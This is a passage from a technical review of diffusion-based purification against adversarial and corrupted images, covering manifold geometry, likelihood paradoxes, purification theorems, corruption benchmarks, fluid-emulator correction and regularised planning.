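Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a small but fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever pole one chooses. Errors are farthest from typical points when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

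Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives only 0.21.

This result may not carry over to photographs. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, whereas a class of photographs is estimated to have about 20 dimensions. The attack also found no errors when Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical error set that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits did not force the network's errors to be that close.

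On-manifold errors can be avoided on the spheres too. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack. A better classifier can therefore remove on-manifold errors, which projecting inputs onto the manifold cannot do.

### High density does not mean familiar

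Purification also assumes that more probable images are more like the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) report an exception in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher densities to photographed house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per colour value and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where lower means more probable. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, this difference makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

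When trained on CIFAR-10, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (another kind of generative model) also gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour received an even higher density, at 0.589 bits. In the other direction, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that images of house numbers lie closer to the middle of the data because they have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. They also showed that making CIFAR-10 images greyer raised their density.

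A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how the middle can have the highest density but almost no samples. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which is highest at r = 0. But there is far more space at larger distances, because the volume of a thin shell grows as r^(d−1) in d dimensions. The probability that a sample lies at distance r is therefore proportional to

r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2),

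which peaks at r = √(d − 1), or almost exactly √d. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin. This shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region that contains nearly all of its samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate it with a uniformly grey image at the origin, which has the highest density of all although the samples never look like it.

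A purifier that only climbed this density would end at the grey image. In Langevin dynamics, the added noise pushes the image outward while the score pulls it inward, and the two balance at a distance of about √d from the grey image. PixelDefend adds no noise, so only the small box around the input keeps the image from drifting toward the mode.

PixelDefend's p-value test has a related weakness, because it flags only low densities. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test also flags high ones. It averages −log p over a batch of images and flags the batch if the result is too far from the model's entropy, the value expected for typical samples. The test worked in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the idea of a typical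 set is hard to extend beyond simple distributions.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to differences in local dimension in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Suppose a model puts a millionth of its probability on a thin line and the rest on a thin sheet. The line is 1 unit long, the sheet is 1 unit square, and both are one ten-millionth of a unit thick. The line has ten million times less volume, so its density is ten times higher even though only one sample in a million comes from it. They argue that simpler images occupy lower-dimensional regions like this line. Their detector therefore classifies an image as in-distribution only if both its density and the local dimension are high.

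Models also tend to assign higher density to simpler images within a single dataset. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density and by how well they compress as JPEGs. The rank correlation was 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.90 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Even a Glow model trained on one complex image ranked the test images much like a model trained on the whole dataset, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. Density therefore partly measures visual simplicity. This may explain some of PixelDefend's result, since both attacks and random noise add fine detail that makes an image harder to compress.

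The paradox is less serious for a purifier than for a detector, because a purifier only compares the densities of similar images, while a detector must compare unrelated ones, such as cats and house numbers. It could still matter for natural corruptions such as fog, which lowers contrast. If greyer images have higher density, following the score may do little to remove the fog. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found that a diffusion model's likelihoods can identify unfamiliar images when it models an image encoder's features instead of pixels. This helps with detection, but the purifiers described so far edit pixels instead of features.

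### Measuring distance with diffusion models

The length of the score may indicate distance from the manifold better than the density does. In the earlier example of a thin sheet, the pull toward the sheet grew with distance. *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* (2025) shows that, for general manifolds, the part of the score perpendicular to the manifold grows without limit as the noise shrinks. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the score's length on one batch of CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose consistently as they increased the attack strength from 0 to 8/255. This supports the first premise, although random noise should lengthen the score too.

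Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model to turn images into noise and back, then trained a classifier to distinguish the reconstructions of attacked images from those of clean ones. The classifier was effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they take as evidence that attacked images do not fit the manifold the diffusion model has learned. But the classifier was trained on labelled attacks and could have used any trace they left, so its success doesn't measure how far attacked images lie from that manifold.

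Diffusion models can also distinguish directions that lead off the manifold from directions along it. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) does this by examining how the score changes around an image. The method was accurate enough to project off-manifold changes back during image generation, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack.

### What a perfect projection could repair

Imagine a purifier P that always returns the nearest point on the true manifold. If a clean image x lies on the manifold and an attacker adds δ, then x is at distance ‖δ‖ from the attacked image. The nearest point on the manifold can't be farther away than that, so

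‖P(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ 2‖δ‖.

The attacker could then succeed only through on-manifold errors that lie within twice the attack's size of x. An ordinary attack moves the image almost perpendicular to the manifold, so P(x + δ) would usually be close to x and the classifier would usually give its original answer. An attacker who knew about P could instead move the image along the manifold, toward the kind of error that Stutz et al. and Gilmer et al. found.

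Diffusion purifiers only partly resemble a perfect projection onto the manifold. Liu and Wei found that they compress changes off the manifold and largely preserve changes along it. But in one CIFAR-10 test, purification increased the average distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, while a perfect projection could at most double it, to 2.16.

Even P, an exact projection onto the data manifold, would leave realistic images unchanged, so it could not fix ordinary test errors or realistic adversarial images. Its effect on corrupted images would depend on the corruption. A foggy photograph may already lie on the manifold if the training data include fog. A photograph with patches pasted over the object lies off the manifold, but the nearest ordinary image may show a different object. P could return a drifting fluid simulation to a realistic state, but not necessarily to the state the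 real fluid would have reached.

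## What has been proved about purification

Most of the theory concerns DiffPure. The theorems describe how its added noise affects an attack and how much of the original image can survive.

### Noise brings clean and attacked images together

Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked images. After the forward process has added noise up to time t, they become p_t and q_t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily samples from p_t can be told apart from samples from q_t:

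D(p_t ‖ q_t) = ∫ p_t(x) log(p_t(x) / q_t(x)) dx.

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Nie and colleagues proved that it never rises as t grows. For smooth densities that decay quickly, they derived the rate:

dD/dt = −½ β(t) ∫ p_t(x) ‖∇ log p_t(x) − ∇ log q_t(x)‖² dx.

The integral is the average squared difference between the two scores. It can't be negative, so the divergence keeps falling until the distributions agree.

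Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, proved the same result for diffusion models that add noise in separate steps. Their argument treats an image before a noise step and the same image after it as a pair. The divergence between clean pairs and attacked pairs can be split in two ways, which must give the same total:

D(before) + 0 = D(after) + D(before, given after).

The zero appears because the step adds noise to clean and attacked images in the same way. The last term is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so D(after) can't exceed D(before).

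Neither proof requires q to contain attacked images. If p describes cats and q describes trucks, the same formula applies, so the noise that hides an attack also hides the difference between the classes. The theorem also doesn't give how much noise is needed to hide a particular attack, because the rate depends on two scores that nobody knows exactly.

### How far the purified image can end up

Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x₀. With probability at least 1 − δ,

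‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + C_δ √(1/α(t*) − 1) + C_s γ(t*).

Here ε_a is the attacker's perturbation and γ(t*) is half the integral of β from 0 to t*. C_δ is slightly more than √(2d) for an image with d colour values, and C_s is twice an assumed limit on the length of the learned score.

The last two terms grow with t*. Together, the two theorems formalise the trade-off between hiding the attack and preserving the image. In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at t* = 0.075 for l-infinity attacks, 0.1 for l2 attacks and 0.15 for attacks that slightly bend the image. The theorems fit this pattern but don't predict where the peaks lie.

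The distance bound is weaker support for purification than it may seem. It is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals the size of the attack, so it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. The proof also uses only the length of the network's output, so it would hold even if the outputs pointed in random directions.

For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the bound's middle term alone is about 14 with colours scaled from 0 to 1, whereas an 8/255 attack moves an image by at most 1.74. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, so the bound hardly limits what the purified picture may show. Liu and Wei's finding that purified images end up farther from the originals is therefore consistent with the theorem.

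The assumed limit on the score is also questionable. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the expected size of the clean image meets a certain condition, the score's length at high noise levels exceeds a fixed fraction of the input's length, so no single limit can hold for every possible input. A limit can still hold over the range of images that occur in practice, but it has to be large because the score near a thin manifold grows as the noise shrinks.

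### What a perfect reverse process returns

Bayes' rule gives a more precise description of purification. The forward process produces x_t = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε, so the clean images that could have led to x_t have probabilities

p(x₀ | x_t) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(−‖x_t − √α x₀‖² / (2(1 − α))).

A perfect reverse process with fresh noise at every step samples its answer from the posterior p(x₀ | x_t), which favours images that are likely under the prior p(x₀) and close to the noisy input x_t. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *DensePure* that the answer always lies where the data have positive density. However, the formula for this posterior assumes that x_t is a clean image plus Gaussian noise, and an attacker breaks that assumption by shifting x_t in a chosen direction.

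Nie and colleagues solved the formula for Gaussian data, and their solution shows which shifts survive. Suppose the data vary with a standard deviation v in some direction, and the added noise has a standard deviation σ relative to the image. On average, the purified image keeps a fraction

v² / (v² + σ²)

of any shift in that direction. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, σ is about 0.17. In a direction across the manifold with v = 0.01, only 0.3% of the shift remains. In a direction along the manifold with v = 1, 97% remains.

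This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect purification to work against ordinary attacks, which point mostly off the manifold.

Real data contain many separate kinds of image, so Xiao and colleagues analysed a simpler purifier that always returns the single most probable x₀. They start the reverse process from √α x_a, the attacked image scaled down without fresh noise. The result has the correct label if every image x′ with a wrong label satisfies

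(x_a − x₀) · (x′ − x₀) < ½‖x′ − x₀‖² + σ² log(p(x₀) / p(x′)).

When x₀ and x′ are equally probable, the logarithm is zero, and the condition means that x_a is still closer to x₀ than to x′. Otherwise, the boundary moves toward the less probable image, and more noise moves it further. The purifier succeeds if it returns any image with the same label as x₀. The full protected region is therefore the union of the regions around all such images, and can be much larger than the region around x₀ alone.

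The condition also has a drawback. Generative models tend to give simple images higher densities, so with enough noise, purification could produce a simple image from another class.

### A two-point example

In the earlier example, the data has only two equally common values, +1 and −1. If an attack moves +1 to 0.6, the purifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to that input. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is 0.4²/(2σ²) = 0.08/σ².

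A deterministic reverse process can't change the order of points on a line, and by symmetry it keeps 0 fixed. It therefore sends every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1. The attacked point ends on the wrong side if the noise moves it below 0, which happens with probability Φ(−0.6/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For the clean point, the probability is Φ(−1/σ).

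A random reverse process instead returns +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)), where y is the noisy value. The table shows this probability averaged over the noise.

| Noise σ | Divergence (nats) | Attacked point wrong, deterministic | Attacked point wrong, random | Clean point wrong, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 11.5% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
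| 1 | 0.08 | 27.4% | 32.5% | 15.9% |

As σ rises from 0.2 to 1, the divergence falls by a factor of 25, but the deterministic process's error rate on the attacked point rises from 0.1% to 27.4%. More noise makes the attacked point harder to distinguish from the clean one, but it also makes both harder to distinguish from −1.

A small divergence D guarantees that a purifier and classifier treat the two cases similarly. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a given outcome can differ between the cases by at most √(D/2), whatever the purifier and classifier do with the noisy values. At σ = 1 this allows a difference of 20 percentage points, and the actual difference in error rates is 11.5 points. The bound does not guarantee that the classification is correct in either case.

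Purification works less well for rare classes. Suppose only 10% of the data are at +1. Under Xiao and colleagues' condition, their purifier returns +1 only for inputs above about 1.10σ². At σ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.27, so the purifier returns the attacked point at 0.6 to +1. At σ = 1 the threshold is 1.10, so the purifier turns even an unattacked +1 into −1.

If the points are equally common and the score is exact, adding the least noise gives the best result, because 0.6 is already closer to +1 than to −1. Real purifiers may need more noise, partly because their learned scores are unreliable so far from the data.

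### Matching distributions, wrong labels

The KL divergence compares whole distributions without matching each attacked image to its clean original. If an attack turned every +1 into −1 and vice versa, the distribution would stay the same and the divergence would be zero at every noise level, yet every label would be wrong. Such an attack would need a large perturbation, but on-manifold adversarial examples raise the same problem.

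*NADD* similarly objects that Nie and colleagues' divergence theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class. Its own theorem concerns a purifier that pulls the image toward a random target near the input. With a well-trained denoiser and a strong enough pull, the result stays within a chosen distance of the input with high probability. If the input is an attacked image, the result therefore stays near that image and might reproduce the attack. The theorem also includes a minimum distance from the input to prevent this, but guarantees it with a probability of only about 1/(5N) for N denoising steps, or 0.5% for 38 steps.

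An attacker also works on one image at a time. After noise is added, the divergence between a clean image and its attacked copy is ‖ε_a‖² / 2σ². This is about 52 nats for the largest 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's σ of 0.17.

The noise is larger than the attack at each colour value, but the small differences between the two images add up over 3,072 values. The centres of the two noisy distributions are about ten standard deviations apart, so someone who knew both images could tell which one the noise had been added to with less than one error in a million.

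This means the divergence can't prove that purification removes the attack, although it might still do so, because a purifier doesn't know both images. Lowering Pinsker's limit to 10 percentage points for this single pair would require a σ of 8.7, about 50 times DiffPure's setting, which would leave almost nothing of the picture. Guarantees for individual images need a different method, based on votes over many noisy copies.

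### Limits on recovering the original

Zollicoffer and colleagues bounded the purification error from both sides. They treat the noise as a communication channel and ask how accurately anyone could recover its input. Let MMSE(t), the minimum mean squared error, be the smallest average squared error that any method could achieve at noise level t. Their bounds are

MMSE(t) − ‖ε_a‖ ≤ average ‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ MMSE(t) + δ(t) + ‖ε_a‖,

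where δ(t) is the extra error of the trained network compared with the best possible denoiser. As the noise increases, MMSE(t) rises, so even a perfect denoiser loses more of the original. In the two-point example it is 0.07 at σ = 0.5 and 0.45 at σ = 1.

As written, the bounds mix an average distance with an average squared distance. These are equal for data at +1 and −1 but not in general, so the formulas are unreliable as numerical limits on real images. The lower bound is correct if root-mean-square error replaces both quantities, so the main conclusion, that noise sets a limit no denoiser can beat, still holds.

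Zollicoffer and colleagues used this analysis to argue for several short rounds of purification. If a purifier runs L rounds, each up to time t/L, their upper bound becomes

L · (MMSE(t/L) + δ(t/L)) + ‖ε_a‖.

For Gaussian data with unit variance, MMSE(t) equals 1 − α(t). In the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, one round of 600 steps gives 0.97, while ten rounds of 60 steps give 10 × 0.041 = 0.41. The ten short rounds do less damage in total because the schedule adds noise slowly at first.

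However, this comparison fixes the number of steps but not the amount of noise. The ten short rounds add far less noise in total, so they also do less to hide an attack. The bound doesn't capture this drawback, because it includes the full attack size ‖ε_a‖ however many rounds the purifier runs.

Before diffusion, LoRID can also compress the image with a Tucker decomposition, which approximates a multidimensional array using fewer numbers. This replaces ‖ε_a‖ in the bound with the compression error plus the part of the attack that survives compression. The bound improves only if this sum is smaller than ‖ε_a‖, which is more likely for large attacks.

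### How much randomness the reverse process needs

A reverse process can use more or less fresh noise without changing the overall distribution of its results. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, prove this for a family of processes with a randomness setting λ between 0 and 1. For DiffPure's type of diffusion, the family is

dx = −½ β(t) [x + (1 + λ²) ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + λ √β(t) dw̄.

Setting λ = 0 gives the deterministic process and λ = 1 the usual random one. If the starting images come from p_t and the score is exact, every λ produces the same distribution of clean images.

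This theorem therefore can't be used to find the best λ for purification, which depends on how each input is linked to its output. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which a purifier adds noise with the deterministic process and removes it by running the same process in reverse. This recovers the input exactly, with the attack intact, even though the distributions are correct at every stage.

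On MNIST, they measured 90.5% accuracy under attack with λ = 0, 93.4% with λ = 0.75 and 93.0% with λ = 1, while clean accuracy stayed close to 99%. A moderate amount of randomness clearly helped, but the difference between 0.75 and 1 is small. Nie and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points between the deterministic and random processes on CIFAR-10. They computed their attacks with a gradient method that Zollicoffer and colleagues found significantly weaker than an alternative, so the true gap may differ.

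In Purify++, Zhang and colleagues compare two types of forward process. Variance-preserving diffusion, which DiffPure uses, shrinks the image as it adds noise, while variance-exploding diffusion leaves the image at full size. The paper proves that the noisy versions of two nearby points start to overlap sooner with the variance-preserving type. But the overlap starts at the same ratio of noise to image in both types, and the variance-preserving type only reaches that ratio sooner. The theorem therefore gives neither type an advantage at a given ratio.

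### Errors in the learned score

The Bayes formula and the result on randomness require the exact score, but a purifier has only a network's estimate. Xiao and colleagues address this by bounding the divergence between the results of the exact and learned reverse processes. Their bound is

½ ∫₀ᵗ β(τ) · average of ‖∇ log p_τ(x) − s(x, τ)‖² dτ,

where the average is over noisy versions of clean images. This is essentially the error that training minimises, so a well-trained model should have a small bound.

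The stated result concerns a reverse process that starts from a particular attacked image, but the proof supports it only on average over starting points drawn from noisy clean data. A process that starts from an attacked image can pass through regions where the training data were scarce and the score is less accurate. An average divergence of 0.01 nats is compatible with a divergence of 10 nats for one starting point in a thousand, and an attacker can search for such points.

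Zollicoffer and colleagues don't require a perfect score, but their δ(t) has a similar weakness because it must bound the network's error on attacked images, even though the network was trained on clean ones.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, point out a related danger for purifiers that follow the score until it reaches zero. The score can be zero at a saddle point of the density, and a learned score can have false zeros that correspond to nothing in the data. In the two-point example, even the exact score is zero at 0, halfway between the two data points.

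Their purifier searches near the input for the image x that minimises

R(x) = average of ‖ε + σ s(x + σε)‖² over Gaussian noise ε.

This is Score-Opt's denoising loss at a single noise level, divided by σ². For small σ, it is approximately

d + σ² (‖s(x)‖² + 2 ∇·s(x)).

∇·s(x) is the divergence of the score. It is negative at a peak of the density and positive at a trough, so a low R(x) favours peaks. The length of the score alone can't be used to distinguish the two. The purifier minimises the highest value of R within a small ball around x to avoid narrow false minima caused by errors in the network.

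Hoang and colleagues prove that this search can recover a local maximum of the density implied by the model as the noise shrinks to zero. The result requires assumptions about the learned score near that maximum, and a suitable maximum must lie within the search radius. The maximum may still belong to the wrong class, and it need not resemble a typical image.

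## Tests without an attacker: corrupted images, drifting simulators and policies

Fog, faulty sensors and accumulated simulator errors can move inputs away from the training data, but they aren't chosen to exploit a purifier's weaknesses. Tests on such inputs show how well projection works when the generative model is the main limitation.

### Using the input's coarse structure as a guide

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA) for ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption test. Like DiffPure, DDA adds noise to an image and runs a diffusion model backward. It also compares the image being generated with the input at every reverse step, to keep the object recognisable.

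The comparison uses a low-pass filter φ, which shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height and then enlarges it again. This removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and colours. From the partly denoised image x_t, DDA estimates the finished image x̂₀ with Tweedie's formula. It then takes an ordinary denoising step and corrects the result:

x(t−1) ← x(t−1) − w ∇‖φ(x_in) − φ(x̂₀)‖.

Here x_in is the corrupted input, the gradient is with respect to x_t, and w sets the strength of the correction. The finished image must resemble the input in its broad shapes, while the diffusion model supplies the fine detail. Guidance on raw pixels, which worked badly in DiffPure's tests, also preserved fine detail, including any noise.

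DDA then runs the classifier on both the corrupted image and the repaired one, and averages the class probabilities. A confident answer on one image outweighs a less confident one on the other. For example, suppose the classifier gives "cat" 90% on the repaired image, but "dog" 40% and "cat" 5% on the corrupted one. The average for "cat" is 47.5%, while the average for "dog" is at most 25%.

### Gains and losses by type of corruption

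In *SteeringTTA*, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested DDA and DiffPure at the highest corruption severity with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, on 500 images for each of the 15 corruption types. The table averages the accuracies within each category.

| Corruption | No purifier | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 6.5% | 5.1% | 50.5% |
| Digital (contrast, stretching, JPEG, pixelation) | 22.8% | 21.7% | 33.8% |
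| Blur (4 types) | 13.0% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Weather (brightness, fog, frost, snow) | 28.5% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| All 15 types | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% |

The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain. Accuracy hardly improves on images corrupted by blur or weather, and it falls slightly on low-contrast images (3.0% to 2.8%) and foggy ones (21.4% to 18.6%). These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that DDA removes fog.

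DiffPure lowered accuracy in every category, and its accuracy on foggy images was only 1.6%. Gao and colleagues also found that it lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C, and they attribute this to its being designed for small, bounded attacks. In their experiments without averaging, adding guidance to the noising and denoising process raised accuracy on images with shot noise from 19.5% to 48.7%, but lowered it on images with glass blur from 13.9% to 12.0%.

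Fog and low contrast change an image's broad shapes and colours, which the guidance preserves. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may also treat such images as natural because its training data included similar ones, which would leave projection nothing to correct.

Changing the filter raises accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others. When Gao and colleagues shrank images by a factor of eight instead of four, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 19.7% on glass blur and from 32.3% to 41.6% on elastic distortion. It fell from 48.7% to 40.4% on shot noise. Choosing the best filter in advance therefore requires knowing which corruption will occur.

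Guidance can even make the corruption worse. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the classifier labelled a frosty photograph of a European fire salamander as a black and gold garden spider, but the correct label was among its top five. After DDA amplified the frost pattern, the top label became "spider web" and the correct label dropped out of the top 25.

Their own method, SteeringTTA, runs four reverse processes in parallel and favours those whose images the classifier labels more confidently, considering only labels that were plausible for the input. It raised average accuracy by only half a point over DDA. Even when they used the true label to choose between the images, the average reached only 33.5%, and accuracy on foggy images was 18.2%, still lower than without a purifier. Better selection among only four candidates couldn't make up for what the diffusion model failed to restore.

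### Stronger classifiers gain less

Gao and colleagues tested DDA with five classifiers on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C and measured the effect of the repaired image separately from the effect of averaging.

| Classifier | Corrupted image | Repaired image | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
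| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

Using the repaired image alone raises the weakest classifier's accuracy by almost 10 points but lowers that of the two strongest. Averaging the predictions on the original and repaired images still helps all five, because the classifiers make different mistakes on each. For the better classifiers, much of DDA's benefit therefore comes from combining two predictions.

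Part of the problem may be that repaired images are not quite like photographs. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Everything to the Synthetic* that diffusion moves images into a synthetic domain that still differs from the classifier's training data. They therefore also adapt the classifier to synthetic images, which gives up the convenience of leaving it unchanged.

DDA's gains also depend on the benchmark. On ImageNet-C̄, whose ten corruptions were chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of Swin-T, from 44.2% to 43.8%, and of ConvNeXt-T, from 47.2% to 46.3%.

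*GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to drawings and other changes of style. On artistic renditions, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 37.0% to 42.0% but lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, from 72.7% to 70.6%. On photographs with artificially altered textures, DDA lowered ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 35.3% to 27.8%.

GDA replaces the coarse filter with three other guides. One moves the image toward a text description such as "photo-realistic", and another preserves the content of small patches. The third favours images for which the classifier gives a consistent and confident answer across several altered copies, but it can also reinforce a wrong answer. GDA scored 44.5%, 76.5% and 41.6% in the same three tests, better than both DDA and no adaptation.

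The main alternative is to adapt the classifier. Tent does this by repeatedly adjusting the network on incoming batches to make its predictions more confident. Gao and colleagues found that, with ResNet-50, Tent was more accurate than DDA (37.8% versus 29.7%) when it received shuffled batches of 64 images with a single type of corruption. Tent's accuracy fell to 10.4% when the images arrived in order of class and to 11.4% when they arrived one at a time. DDA treats each image separately, so neither change affects it.

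DDA is also slow, taking 13.5 seconds per image on the graphics card used in the tests. A faster sampler reduced this to 2.4 seconds but lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a later method called Decorruptor-CM needs fewer steps because it distils a diffusion model into a faster one. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced this method, which is trained on artificially damaged images. This gives up some of the original appeal of purification, which needs no examples of the damage.

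### Simulators that drift

A simulator that takes its own predictions as input may need repeated repair, whereas a photograph needs it only once. *Thermalizer* (Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna, 2025) studies neural emulators of turbulent fluids, which predict the fluid's next state from its current one much faster than a conventional equation solver.

Let Q(· | y) be the true distribution of the next state after state y, and Q̂(· | y) the emulator's. Over a long run of T steps, the divergence between true and emulated trajectories depends on which comes first:

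D(true ‖ emulated) ≈ T · average over true states y of D(Q(· | y) ‖ Q̂(· | y)),

D(emulated ‖ true) ≈ T · average over emulated states y of D(Q̂(· | y) ‖ Q(· | y)).

Training keeps the first average small because it uses true states. The second average is taken over the states that the emulator visits. Training doesn't control the emulator's errors there, so they can compound.

Because of chaos, two real fluids that start in almost the same state soon follow different paths, so even an excellent emulator can't match a particular simulation for long. But a run that is wrong as a forecast can still look like a real flow. Thermalizer is meant to keep the flow realistic.

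Thermalizer uses a diffusion model trained on individual fluid states. The network has an extra output that estimates how much noise a state contains. This estimate is computed after every emulator step, and the state is corrected only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. To correct the state, Thermalizer adds noise at the estimated level and then denoises it to a chosen minimum noise level. The emulator continues from the corrected state.

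The theoretical argument resembles the one for DiffPure. If the denoiser is accurate and the noise level is the one that best matches the emulator's errors, the correction can't increase the divergence from the distribution of true states. The gain can be large when the errors look like Gaussian noise, but an emulator's errors may not look like that.

Pedersen and colleagues tested two turbulent systems: Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a regular force, and a two-layer model of rotating fluid, of a kind used in climate science. Without correction, errors in an example of Kolmogorov flow became visible after about 3,500 steps, and the run had diverged completely by 5,000. Uncorrected runs of the two-layer model diverged after about 4,000 steps. With the correction, all 40 runs of Kolmogorov flow and all 20 of the two-layer model stayed stable for the full 10,000 steps. Further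 runs stayed stable for 100,000 steps.

With one emulator of the rotating fluid, the correction needed only about 140 denoising steps in a 10,000-step run. However, the noise check runs at every step and takes about 60% as much computation as the emulator step itself. The flow lost its resemblance to earlier states at a rate not significantly different from the conventional solver's, so the corrections did not noticeably disrupt the motion.

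This is stronger evidence for projection than the results on foggy photographs, because the same emulators usually failed without projection. However, long corrected runs of the rotating fluid were stable but consistently had too little kinetic energy. Setting the thresholds also required a brute-force search for every combination of emulator and diffusion model.

Pedersen and colleagues also considered Langevin dynamics, but found the score too unstable at very low noise, where it is accurate only near the training data. They restricted the method to systems whose statistics stay the same over time. If the real climate had moved beyond the training data, correcting toward the old distribution could remove the change the simulation was meant to predict.

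### Keeping plans familiar

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the result of each action, then searches for a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward. The search can find actions that score well only because the prediction is wrong. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compares this to an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, although the misleading inputs come from an optimiser and nobody intends harm.

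They illustrate this with a simulated chemical reactor, whose controller had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves. The planned valve settings changed abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction. Its pressure exceeded the safety limit of 300 kilopascals.

Their remedy changes the search instead of repairing the finished plan. The agent maximises

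sum of predicted rewards + α · sum of log p(x),

where each x is a short stretch of observations and actions, p is the density of the agent's past experience, and α sets the price of unfamiliarity. In practice, they replace −log p(x) with the denoising error ‖g(x) − x‖², where g is a network that removes noise. By Tweedie's formula, g(x) − x is approximately σ² times the score, so a large error suggests that the plan is far from past experience.

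The denoising error, like the length of the score, does not distinguish a peak of the density from a trough, so it can't rank plans by probability. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019) therefore uses a network that outputs an energy E(x), and it subtracts αE(x) from the reward. It trains the network by denoising, so that −∇E matches the score of slightly noisy data. The energy also helps search methods that compare plans without gradients.

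Both papers ran tests on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, using prediction models trained on 300 episodes. The usual planner samples many plans and searches near the best ones.

| Planner | Average return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Sampling with denoising penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Sampling with energy penalty | 13,052 ± 2,814 |
| Gradient search with denoising penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

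The penalties raised the average return by 18% or 19%, but individual results varied by more than that, and neither penalty was clearly better. Gradient search gives more convincing evidence that a penalty helps. It failed completely without one because its actions made the simulator unstable, but with the penalty it did better than the original sampling planner.

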